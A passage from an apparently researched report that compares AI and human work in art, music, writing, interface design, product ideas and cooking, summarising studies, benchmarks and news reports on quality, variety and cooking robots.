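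Van Hees and colleagues told DALL-E 2 which painter to imitate, while Rondini and colleagues let the artists and the unaided AI decide what to draw. The results may differ because AI is better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them. The difference could also reflect the models, since Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 are both well behind current image generators.

### Songs by people and songs by AI

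Whether listeners can identify AI music depends partly on what they compare it with. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one human and one made by ordinary users of Suno, a commercial song generator. The researchers randomly varied how similar the two songs were. Listeners picked out the AI song more reliably when the pair was similar, probably because an odd voice or a technical flaw is easier to hear when the style is the same. Studies that pair very different songs might therefore underestimate how well people can detect AI music.

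*TuneJury* (2026) includes blind preference comparisons among many sources of music, in which two versions of the AI music generator Suno won 67–69% of the time and human recordings won 59%. If Suno and the human recordings faced equally strong competition, the Bradley–Terry model implies that Suno would win about 60% of direct comparisons between them. But most of those recordings were by amateurs, so this doesn't show that listeners prefer Suno to professional musicians.

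The Suno versions in that comparison, 3 and 3.5, are also old. In *YuE2* (2026), experts compared the paper's own song generator with several newer ones and preferred Suno 6 overall. This shows that AI music is improving, but the comparison included only AI songs, so it can't show how close they are to the work of good human musicians.

### Does fluent AI prose leave good readers cold?

Many writers think the surveys miss what matters. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, for example, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, from subjective intelligence, which deals with vague questions such as how to live a good life. He argues that training can improve objective intelligence but not subjective intelligence, and that no amount of the first can be exchanged for the second.

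Mastroianni can't fault AI's grammar, but he writes of its prose, "I drag my eyes across the words and I feel nothing." He finds it hard to say what is missing. He argues that developers can't train a model to fix a fault they can't measure, so he expects that bigger models won't solve the problem. Other writers have been more specific. *Fabula* (2026), a project to build a writing assistant, summarises their complaints about AI fiction as repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings that preach.

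The expert judgements support part of Mastroianni's complaint. When models worked only from instructions, trained writers who didn't know who had written each passage chose the models' passages only 27% of the time, so the complaint isn't just prejudice against the AI label. General readers mostly didn't share it, though Mastroianni could fairly reply that his claim was about people who care about words.

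But the fine-tuning result is hard to reconcile with his explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model to predict the next words in good books, without needing to define or measure what was missing, and experts went from disliking its prose to slightly preferring it. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So at least some of the deadness that critics hear is particular to standard AI models, and training can remove it.

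The habit seems to persist in models that haven't had this treatment. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models can recognise AI writing about as well as specialised detectors and can often name the company whose model produced it.

The fine-tuning study doesn't refute all of Mastroianni's argument. He also complains about AI's ideas, which the study didn't test because both sides received a detailed account of what to write. The models also imitated a voice that a living author had spent years developing. Writing well in the style of Han Kang after training on all of her books is very different from developing a new style.

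Mastroianni sometimes asks leading models to write one of his posts, but he always knows which version is his, so his test isn't blind either. A fairer test would be to fine-tune a model on his past posts, give it a new subject, and ask regular readers to choose between its post and his.

### The best living artists and the test of time

Most of the people AI has beaten in these tests weren't at the top of their field, or weren't doing their usual kind of work. The MFA writers were aged 25 to 35 and were imitating others, Lawrence's novelists were working in an unfamiliar form, and the recordings in *TuneJury* were mostly amateur. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) compared a story by Alberto Moravia, one of Italy's leading twentieth-century novelists, with two by ChatGPT-4o. Readers slightly preferred the ChatGPT stories, but the test had only 20 readers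 and one story by Moravia.

The closest thing to a contest with leading living authors appears in Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, a conversation about an essay by the novelist Vauhini Vara. She says Chakrabarty showed creative writing students AI imitations of Junot Díaz, Sigrid Nunez and Tony Tulathimutte alongside the authors' own work. The students either preferred the imitations or couldn't tell the difference. The imitations again came from models trained on the authors' books. None of these studies compared a model's original novel or album blind with a new one by a leading living artist.

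Artists have been less impressed by AI imitations of their own work. For *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), Dinu, Mihail and colleagues asked twelve contemporary artists to grade ChatGPT's imitations of their works. The artists said the images lacked context and intention, and compared them to paraphrases. But they knew which images were the AI's, and few people are neutral about imitations of their own work.

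None of these studies measures lasting reputation. They record opinions formed soon after a first reading, viewing or hearing, when easy and pleasant work has an advantage. A difficult poem may reward rereading, which none of these tests included. Researchers could get an early hint of which works will last by asking the same readers a year later which passages they remember.

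## How does AI design compare with that of human designers?

AI models do about as well as professional designers at meeting a short written brief, but by default their work is much more repetitive. Unlike a picture, which can succeed just by pleasing the viewer, a design also has to serve a practical purpose. A dentist's booking page, for example, has to show the right times and prices, look good and let patients book easily. The dentist may also want it to look different from a nearby practice's page.

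### Meeting a short brief

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole et al., 2026) tested 15 leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on designing screens for websites and software. Each of its 80 tasks had two versions with the same goal but different products, making 160 briefs. Human designers worked from the same briefs and could adapt designs from public galleries, as designers often do.

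One brief is for a mortgage application page for a company called Hearthline. It gives the borrower's name, the price of the house ($420,000) and the down payment ($84,000), but leaves the layout, the colours and most of the wording open. The researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each brief, and this one has 18. For example, the page must show the exact price and have a control for moving to the next step, and any loan amount it shows must be $336,000. *Appropriateness* is the percentage of these criteria that a design meets.

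Opus 5.5 met 99.2% of the criteria on average, the human designers met 98.0%, and the weakest of the 15 models met 93.4%. The most common faults were missing controls and sample data with totals that didn't add up. Opus 5.5's 1.2-point lead over the human designers is too small to matter to most clients, and scores on this measure can hardly go any higher. The criteria also cover only whether a button is there, not whether people can find it.

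### Complete freelance projects

Clients often want more than a single page. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, graphic design and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

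An AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet the items on a rubric and still fall below professional standards.

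In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Many failures were crude. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI work and missing parts in 35.7%. The few successes included logos, advertising images and sound effects.

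By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 followed with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from giving the agents more resources and feedback. In 2025 they had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer models had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, as well as more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it.

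Even so, Fable 5 failed on about five projects out of six. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was misshapen.

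The team also built an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. The Center for AI Safety attributes the gap to the judge's poor ability to use design software, since a judge can only notice the trick in the bathroom project by opening it and inspecting the model.

The same model, GPT-5.5, matched or beat professionals' office work in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The gap between that and 6.3% is probably due mostly to the type of project. A floor plan, a 3D model and a set of pictures must all agree, and one bad file can spoil the whole delivery. Like GDPval, the test compares AI with one professional per project, not with the best in the field.

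### Do AI designs look good and work for people?

AI seems to do best at single flat images, such as logos and advertisements, and worse at work with many connected parts. Few blind studies compare how good AI and human designs look, and the professionals in the Human Creativity Benchmark judged only AI work. Advertising provides better evidence of whether a design works, because websites record how often people click on each ad.

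Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used AI to generate background images of nature for an outdoor-activities company's live Instagram campaign. Their system learned from the public's responses which images to try next and took the company's brand standards into account. People clicked on its ads 0.98% of the time, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. A system that optimised images only for beauty reached 0.78%, so the most attractive images were not the most effective.

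Eighteen months later, the company ran the same AI images against its current human-made campaign, and the AI's lead shrank from about 50% to about 4% (3.38% against 3.24%). Fashions may have changed, or the newer human campaign may have been better. The study covers only one company, and its first test included only one designer.

Other studies mostly find that AI has a small advantage or none. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than experts' ads. Using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant gain, and telling people that AI had made an ad cut clicks by 31.5%. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI ads built on principles of persuasion to human ads 59.1% of the time, but AI ads tailored to readers' personalities tied with human ones. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a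 test on the social network X in which ads by a person working with AI did about as well overall as ads by two people.

The largest study covers more than 16 billion ad impressions from 7,000 advertisers. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, AI ads did best when they didn't look AI-made, and people thought that about 59% of the AI ads could be human work. Small advertisers gained the most, perhaps because they started with weaker designs.

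AdNews's *Study: AI ads match human creative* describes a study for Taboola, an advertising platform, that also involved researchers from the same universities. AI ads had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human ads, but the two did about equally well under the researchers' tightest controls. The controls matter because advertisers who choose AI may also sell different products, which could affect click rates.

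On this evidence, AI can match or modestly beat ordinary professionals at getting clicks. But people who click may not buy, and a misleading ad can get plenty of clicks. Clicks are also weak evidence of whether people can use a more complicated design. Design Creativity Bench included no user testing, so nobody timed borrowers filling in the Hearthline form or counted how many gave up.

### How different are the designs from each other?

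Rusia and colleagues measured variety with a program that gives any two pages a similarity score *S* between 0 and 1. It divides each page into parts, such as a navigation bar or a table, and looks for matching parts on the other page. The researchers trained it to ignore changes in wording, icons and spacing but to respond to changes in structure. Layout makes up 90% of the score and colour 10%. When people judged which of two pairs of pages was more alike, the program's scores matched their judgments in 82.5% of the clear cases, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

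The *distinctiveness* of a pair is 1 − *S*. The benchmark uses it in two ways:

- **Originality** is the average distinctiveness between a model's page and pages that models from other companies made for the same brief. For the human designers, it is the average between their pages and the models' pages.
- **Creative range** is the average distinctiveness between one model's pages for the two versions of a task, such as the same kind of form for two different businesses.

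| | 15 models | Best model | Human designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 93.4–99.2% | 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.0% |
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.646 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.764 |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.634 (GLM-5.3) | 0.902 |

The models' pages resembled each other more than they resembled the human pages, even though different companies trained the models. GPT-6 Astra was the most original model but had the narrowest creative range, at 0.472, meaning that it has its own style but uses it for almost everything. Human designers' pages for two versions of the same task differed more than a typical model's pages for two unrelated tasks, which scored 0.811.

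There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. The models ran with default settings, and nobody asked them to be original. The human pages came from several designers, so the two pages in a pair may have been made by different people, while the same model made both pages in each of its pairs. Galleries of striking designs probably also added to the human variety. All the authors work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and so has a commercial interest in showing the weaknesses of general models.

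Distinctive work isn't necessarily good. Seed 1.6 Flash, a weaker model that the researchers added later, scored 0.810 for originality, above the human designers, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. Familiar layouts can also help people find things, such as the password settings. The gap in creative range is large enough that the models are probably more repetitive than people, but it is unclear how much of the extra human variety was useful.

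### Winning every comparison with a worse collection

Most tests compare only two designs at a time, so it is easy to miss how similar an AI system's designs are to each other. Suppose a shop sells mugs to three equal-sized groups of customers, who score designs out of 10. An AI system always makes much the same pleasant mug, while three human designers each have a strong style.

| Design | Fans of plain mugs | Fans of flowers | Fans of jokes | Average |
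|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's mug | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Designer A, plain | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Designer B, floral | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Designer C, comic | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 |

The AI's mug has a higher average than each human mug, and two-thirds of customers prefer it in every comparison. But a shop with several mugs on the shelf lets customers choose, so the value of a collection is

average over customers of (the customer's highest score for any mug in the collection)

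This is 9 for the three human mugs and still 7 for three versions of the AI's mug. Even two of the human mugs, with an average of 7.7, beat the AI's collection.

Repetitiveness matters more when people need many different designs. A city wants all its stop signs to look alike, so one excellent design is enough. But a furniture shop, a publisher of book covers or a street full of cafés needs many designs, so a repetitive designer's win rate can overstate how well it would do there.

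### Would people buy AI's product ideas?

Variety also protects against bad luck. If each of a human team's ten ideas has an independent 20% chance of becoming a hit, the team has an 89% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If an AI system's ideas each have a 30% chance, but all ten are really the same idea, its chance of a hit is still 30%.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality and variety of product ideas from business students and GPT-4. The students had produced 200 ideas in 2021 for products that college students could buy for $50 or less, such as a high-heeled shoe that converts for walking. GPT-4 produced another 200, half of them after being given six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

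The average purchase score was 40.4% for the business students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 49.3% when it was given examples. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. More persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because ratings barely changed when an AI model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. However, people may not buy what they say they would, and business students aren't professional product designers.

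GPT-4's ideas were slightly less novel than the students' and less varied as a set. It still produced most of the highest-rated ideas, so a more varied source of ideas isn't automatically a better one. But people rated each idea separately, and a company might gain little from launching several nearly identical products.

Ideas also become less varied when people use AI for help. In an experiment described in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people invented toys using a brick and a fan, and 94% of the ideas from those who used ChatGPT had overlapping concepts.

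### Can prompting or training reduce the sameness?

Raising a model's temperature often does little to make its ideas more varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) looks for better remedies by examining why AI ideas converge. It suggests that a group of people produces varied ideas because each person knows different things, while every session with a model starts from the same knowledge. For example, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes, which few other people would think of.

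Deng and colleagues had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each produce ten ideas for fitness products. To measure variety, they sorted the ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, then counted the different combinations. Earlier studies often measured variety from the wording, which can exaggerate the gap between people and AI because people phrase the same idea in many ways.

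| Who produced the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no special instructions | 89 |
| GPT-4o, playing well-known fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o, playing randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 |

The ordinary characters included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They probably worked better than the entrepreneurs because texts often mention famous innovators together, so a model associates them with similar ideas.

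When the model played a character, it stuck more closely to its first ideas within each session. Deng and colleagues countered this by having it write short titles first, revise them to be more different from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. With both methods together, the AI ideas were more varied than the human ones.

Terwiesch and colleagues also made AI's ideas nearly as varied as people's, for example by combining ideas from different companies' models or giving the model different characters and constraints. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 helped too, though AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored.

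These experiments show that much of the sameness in product ideas comes from how people use the models, and the same may be true of web pages. But the experiments measured variety, not quality. Most users also won't bother with 99 characters, so their results will be close to the default.

It is unclear whether newer models will solve the lack of variety on their own. Terwiesch and colleagues found that more recent models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Deng and colleagues, however, found less variety in a newer model when they compared the first idea from each session. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, compared with about 9 for GPT-4o and 4 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Since a single idea covers three categories, the first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions fell into nearly the same categories.

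Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes this. Rusia and colleagues note that it is usually attributed to training on people's preferences, but recent work suggests that the problem may begin in pretraining. If so, changing only the preference training may not fix it. Fine-tuning can change a model's style, as it did for the copies of GPT-4o trained on individual authors' books. But a model trained on one designer's work could easily be just as repetitive in a new style, so a company that wanted variety would need many such models or one trained to vary its designs.

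### Is choosing the problem the hard part?

Designers often argue that these tests start after the hardest part of the job is over. A restaurant owner may ask for a new menu because diners order slowly, but a good designer may find that the lighting is too dim to read by. The designer has to visit the restaurant and be willing to question the brief to notice this. Rittel and Webber made a similar point about wicked problems, which they said cannot be stated definitively.

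The Remote Labor Index largely leaves out this part of the work. It excludes projects that require talking with the client or working in a team. The professional who did each job also supplied its brief and files, and the researchers checked that these contained everything needed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same criticism of both this index and GDPval, and concludes that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do the work of a digital profession from start to finish.

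One reply is that AI can learn context too. Daviet and Nishimura's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* presents their advertising system as a way to find images that both perform well and suit the brand. The system learned from customers' responses what they liked, so nobody had to explain it in advance. GPT-4 also had to choose which problems its product ideas would address, since its instructions specified only the buyers and the price.

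But people may still be better at finding problems. In Terwiesch and colleagues' experiments, one of the most successful ways to make AI ideas more varied was to have people identify unmet needs and let AI propose solutions. An Instagram campaign also gets thousands of responses in a few days, while a restaurant may change its menu once a year.

Part of the designers' advantage is access to information about the client. If a written brief doesn't mention that the dining room is dim, an AI system working only from the brief can't account for it, and neither can a designer who has never visited. A restaurant could give an AI system its order times, customer reviews and photographs of the room, along with staff members' answers to its questions. The system might then have more information about the business than a freelancer hired for a week. A fair test would give an AI agent and a designer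 the same client and records, let both ask questions, and compare how quickly diners ordered with each design.

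## Can AI cook better than people?

AI can invent recipes that people enjoy, and robots can cook many dishes reliably, but there seems to be no good evidence yet that either outdoes skilled chefs. A chef has to invent a dish, cook it, and adjust it by taste along the way. Researchers have mostly tested machines on one of these skills at a time, with people doing the rest.

### Inventing a burger from written recipes

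*Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (Tac, Gardner and Kuhl, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a good burger from recipes alone. It reduced 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com to lists of ingredients and weights. The recipes used 146 different ingredients, which can be combined in about 9 × 10⁴³ ways, so nobody could taste more than a tiny fraction of the possible burgers.

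The researchers used a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. During training, a program takes a real ingredient list and randomly switches ingredients in and out until the list is random. A neural network learns to undo each step. It can then start from a random list and gradually turn it into the ingredients for a plausible burger. A second network learns to fill in the weight of each ingredient in a similar way.

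The team generated a million recipes and chose which ones to cook partly by a "palatability" score. This score really measures popularity, because a recipe scores higher the more often the model produces it. To avoid choosing a standard burger, the team also counted how many ingredients differed substantially between each generated recipe and the recipes in the training data. An ingredient counted as different if only one of the two recipes contained it, or if one used at least twice as much as the other. Among the recipes with at least six such differences, the model produced "Delicious Burger 2" most often.

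The model learned what people put in burgers, but it had no ratings from anyone who had eaten one. People's choice of ingredients is a reasonable clue to what they like, but relying on it favours safe combinations.

The AI recipes gave only ingredients and quantities, so an executive chef worked out how to prepare and cook each burger. Other chefs then made them at a restaurant in San Francisco, where 101 people tasted five AI burgers and a Big Mac without knowing which was which, and rated each from 1 to 7.

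| Burger | How the team chose it | Overall liking | Flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | For comparison | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Delicious Burger 1 | Popular, at least 3 differences | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Delicious Burger 2 | Popular, at least 6 differences | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Sustainable Burger 1 (mushroom) | Low environmental impact | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Nutritious Burger (bean) | High nutrition score | 3.8 | 4.0 |

A fifth AI burger, a blend of beef and mushroom, scored about the same as the Big Mac. The team had labelled it sustainable, but its estimated environmental impact was slightly higher than the Big Mac's.

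### Did AI beat the Big Mac?

Delicious Burger 2's lead of 0.4 points in overall liking is small. If ratings followed bell curves and were independent, a random rating of that burger would beat a random rating of the Big Mac about 58% of the time. The lead was barely statistically significant, and the researchers didn't correct for making 15 comparisons (five burgers against the Big Mac on three ratings each). With that many, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. Both delicious burgers also scored higher than the Big Mac for flavour, which is somewhat reassuring.

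A bigger problem is that the burgers weren't equally fresh. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (Tac, Koosis and Kuhl, 2026) reports that the AI burgers came fresh from the restaurant's kitchen, while the Big Mac came from McDonald's and waited on a heated tray. Freshness may therefore explain part of the AI's lead. A better test would have had the same chefs cook a popular human recipe from the same website.

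A Big Mac is also far from the best human cooking, so beating it is a modest achievement. McDonald's designed it to be cheap, quick and the same everywhere, and the tasters gave it only 5.3 out of 7.

In Stanford's *AI designs the ideal burger for taste, health, and planet*, project leader Ellen Kuhl says the model learned what makes food appealing to the human palate. One piece of evidence is that it rediscovered the Big Mac, which wasn't in its training data. However, this took an average of 7.3 million random samples, and a recipe with the same ingredients counted as a match even if their weights differed by almost a factor of two. The result shows that the model learned what a typical burger contains, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned what would make one taste better.

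*Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (Tac and Kuhl, October 2026) reported a second tasting. Tac and Kuhl added 469 plant-based recipes to the training data and made six new meatless burgers. A mushroom burger scored 5.3 for overall liking, the same as the Big Mac in the first survey, and had less than a third of the Big Mac's estimated environmental impact. The others scored between 3.1 (savoury oat) and 4.6 (chickpea).

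That is a good result for a meatless burger, but a different group of people had rated the Big Mac, and this time the chef also adjusted the AI's quantities. Tac and Kuhl say the scores therefore reflect the whole collaboration between people and AI, not what the AI could do alone.

### Does more searching produce better recipes?

A program can generate a recipe with very little compute, so searching for longer might turn up an excellent one. In August 2026, Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand tried this in *Recipes for Creativity*, using the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American recipe contest. A language model wrote recipes, another model scored them by the contest's criteria, and the program added the best ones to the instructions for the next round. It kept the recipes in several separate groups so that they wouldn't all become alike.

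Four AI models then rated the final recipes for creativity from 1 to 5. Recipes from 5, 15 and 30 rounds of search averaged 3.921, 3.835 and 3.927, so running 30 rounds instead of 5 made almost no difference. The contest's winning recipe and 29 other human entries scored lower than the AI recipes, averaging 3.638.

A further test suggests that this is because the search mainly improved the score it was optimizing. Compared with a single round, repeated search raised the contest score from 4.00 to 4.71, but creativity, which the search didn't measure, stayed at about 4.1.

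Nobody cooked or tasted any of these recipes, including one for bread rolls topped with crispy ham, tomatoes in yuzu syrup, and whipped cream flavoured with matcha and parmesan.

### Learning from people who taste

Well before the current generation of AI models, researchers had built systems that improved food by asking people to eat it. These systems used *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding good settings when each attempt is expensive. It works like this:

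1. **Propose:** a program suggests a recipe.
2. **Cook:** a person or robot makes it.
3. **Rate:** people taste it and give it a score.
4. **Update:** the program revises its predictions for every possible recipe, including those nobody has tried.

For each recipe, the program predicts a score *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*, which is smaller for recipes similar to ones that people have already tasted. One common rule is to choose the recipe with the largest *expected improvement* over the best score so far, *b*:

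expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) / *σ*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of *z*. Suppose the best cookie so far scored 5.0. A close variation has a predicted score of 5.1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a strange cookie with chilli has a predicted score of 4.8 with an uncertainty of 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.11 for the variation and 0.23 for the chilli cookie. The program therefore suggests the chilli cookie, even though it will probably be worse, because it has a greater chance of being much better.

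Google used this rule in 2017 to improve chocolate chip cookies, as Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*. The program could vary ingredients such as sugar, salt, vanilla and chocolate. Staff in Pittsburgh tasted 90 recipes, and staff at the company's California headquarters tasted another 54. In California, each recipe received about 56 ratings, and the chefs could edit or veto a suggestion before baking it.

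The best California cookie scored 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent". It had much less sugar than the original Toll House recipe. The best Pittsburgh cookies contained cayenne pepper, which many tasters liked but some didn't. Kochanski and colleagues concluded that aiming for the highest average score had been a limitation, and that personalising the cookies might be better.

The method clearly improved the cookies, but the researchers compared them with random recipes within the same ranges. A professional pastry chef would have been much harder to beat.

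In *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Junge, Hughes and colleagues had a robot do the cooking as well. Their robot arm at Cambridge made 73 omelettes in six experiments and could vary the salt, pepper, whisking, mixing and cooking time. Tasters rated the omelettes' flavour, appearance and texture.

In four of the experiments, the program chose the settings for each omelette after receiving the score for the previous one. In the other two, the robot cooked a batch with widely spread settings, and tasters could revise their earlier scores as they learned how much omelettes could vary. The program then calculated the best settings. The batch method appeared to work better, but the measure of improvement multiplied the gain in score by how widely the settings had varied, which favours the batch method. The comparison also included only eight tasters.

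### How many tastings can a machine afford?

The omelette team couldn't simply run more trials, because people get full and forget what earlier omelettes tasted like. Food Technology quoted Daniel Golovin of the cookie project making a similar point: "The trick is to do this as few times as possible."

Games have no such limit. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess a second during the training described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). At that rate, it took about a tenth of a second to play one game for every cookie recipe Google baked.

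A company that spent more could do better than Google did. If each rating cost $2, including the food, and each recipe needed 50 ratings, $10 million would pay to test 100,000 recipes.

| Project | Attempts | Time AlphaZero took to play as many games |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge omelettes | 73 | 0.05 seconds |
| Google cookies | 144 | 0.1 seconds |
| Imagined $10 million project | 100,000 | 74 seconds |
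| AlphaZero | 44 million | 9 hours |

This comparison makes cooking look harder than it is. AlphaZero started with random moves, while the cookie program started with only a handful of ingredients to adjust, each within a sensible range. A few dozen tastings can improve a recipe a lot when people have already settled most of it, but they are much less useful for exploring thousands of unfamiliar combinations.

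Tasting also requires more people as the food gets better. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, as the Big Mac's did, and a separate group tastes each dish. Researchers would need about 220 tasters per dish to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points, and about 3,500 per dish for a difference of 0.1 points. A program trying to improve on a great chef's soup would probably need to detect differences closer to 0.1 points.

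Developers could hold fewer tastings if they trained a model to predict the ratings. Tac and Kuhl built a statistical model that predicts how much people like a burger's flavour from the words they tick to describe it, such as "good aftertaste". When they applied it to the burgers from the first tasting, its predictions were off by only 0.2 points on average. But people still had to eat the burgers before they could describe them. A model that predicted liking from a recipe alone could score millions of dishes, with the usual risk that the top-scoring dishes would be ones it overrates.

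### Robot cooks in China

Robots have made more progress in carrying out recipes. The *Huzhou Daily* report *机器人大厨上岗，能征服食客的味蕾吗？* (施, 2026) cites China's hotel association as saying that stir-frying robots have reached a 30% share in Chinese fast-food chains and mass-market restaurants. It is unclear whether that is a share of kitchens or of dishes.

A typical machine has a heated wok that stirs or turns by itself, with dispensers for oil and seasoning. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes the Xinchushi X7, which can heat its wok to 300°C in 15 seconds and makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes. Its maker says the machine keeps the wok within 1°C of the target temperature. Restaurants in a chain can all download the same recipe.

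The skill still comes largely from people. 央视新闻's *当人工智能遇上人间烟火 解锁AI新“食”尚* (2026), a Chinese television report, features Zhu Xin, a chef with 23 years' experience who taught a machine more than 3,000 dishes in a year. He breaks each dish down into oil temperatures, stirring times and seasoning amounts. 刘 and 李 (2026) report in *销量飙涨超200%！这个百亿风口，越“炒”越旺* that a recipe developer at a Shenzhen laboratory has a robot cook 20 to 30 trial dishes a day and saves the recipe when the taste is right. This is the same loop as Google's, except that one expert replaces both the tasters and the program.

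A national standard for commercial cooking machines came into force on 1 November 2026. According to 施, it covers temperature control, how evenly the machine stirs, and cooking fumes. Instruments can measure all three, but they can't measure whether the food tastes good.

### Do the robots' dishes taste as good?

Opinions vary on whether machines cook as well as people. A restaurant buyer told 刘 and 李 that the robots' dishes reach about 80% of a master chef's level. A visitor to the Xinchushi showroom told China Daily he could hardly tell the machine-cooked beef from a chef's. Residents at a canteen in Hangzhou said the machine's food was better than hand-cooked food, according to 中国蓝新闻's *杭州社区食堂AI机器炒菜比人炒还好吃* (2026).

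None of these people compared dishes blind, and the man in the showroom was the manufacturer's guest. Many pupils at a school in Guangzhou didn't realise at first that a robot had cooked their lunch, but they had no chef's version to compare it with. Blind comparisons of robots and chefs are hard to find, although one would be cheap to run. A chef could cook a dish by hand, a robot could cook the same recipe from the same ingredients, and diners could taste both fresh without knowing which was which.

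Cooking robots often compete with people who aren't chefs. *机器掌勺 湘菜能否守住那口“锅气”？* (匡, 2026) reports from a canteen in Changsha where five people do work that would normally take more than ten. One of the men operating the robots said that he has no professional training and that they cook much better than he does. This is probably common, because Chinese restaurants have trouble finding chefs. The robots' 30% share is therefore better evidence that they are cheap and good enough than that they are better than chefs.

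### Adjusting the food as it cooks

Fang Wei, a chef with more than 30 years' experience, told 施 that he thinks the machines lack a cook's ability to adjust. One day's fish may be fatter than the next day's, so a cook has to change the heat and keep tasting and correcting the seasoning. A robot that follows fixed instructions will cook both fish the same way, however accurately it controls the temperature.

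Manufacturers are working on the first of these problems. 刘 and 李 describe new robots with a camera that films the wok at 30 frames a second. The software recognises the condition of the ingredients and how they are cut, adjusts the heat, and determines when the dish is done. This may well be enough for the fatter fish, since people also judge doneness partly by eye. But the claims come from the manufacturer, and without test results it is hard to know how often the software judges correctly.

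A camera can't show whether a sauce needs more salt. A probe could measure the salt, and electronic noses can detect some of the chemicals that food gives off. But a robot would still have to predict from these measurements whether people will like the taste.

The burger researchers, Tac, Koosis and Kuhl, ran into this difficulty with texture, which sounds easier to measure than flavour. They squeezed samples of each patty twice in a machine that imitates chewing. The hardest patty was about 70 times as hard as the softest, yet neither hardness nor stiffness was significantly related to how people described the texture. Resilience, or how well a patty springs back, was closely related to four descriptions, including "tough" and "holds together". But with only six patties and dozens of possible relationships, some of these relationships could be coincidences.

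Restaurants can also divide the work between robots and people. At a noodle shop in Huzhou, a robot makes the dry stir-fried toppings, and people make the ones with broth. A human cook can taste a soup several times while it simmers but has little time to taste a two-minute stir-fry, so a robot that can't taste is at more of a disadvantage with soup.

### Consistency against peak quality

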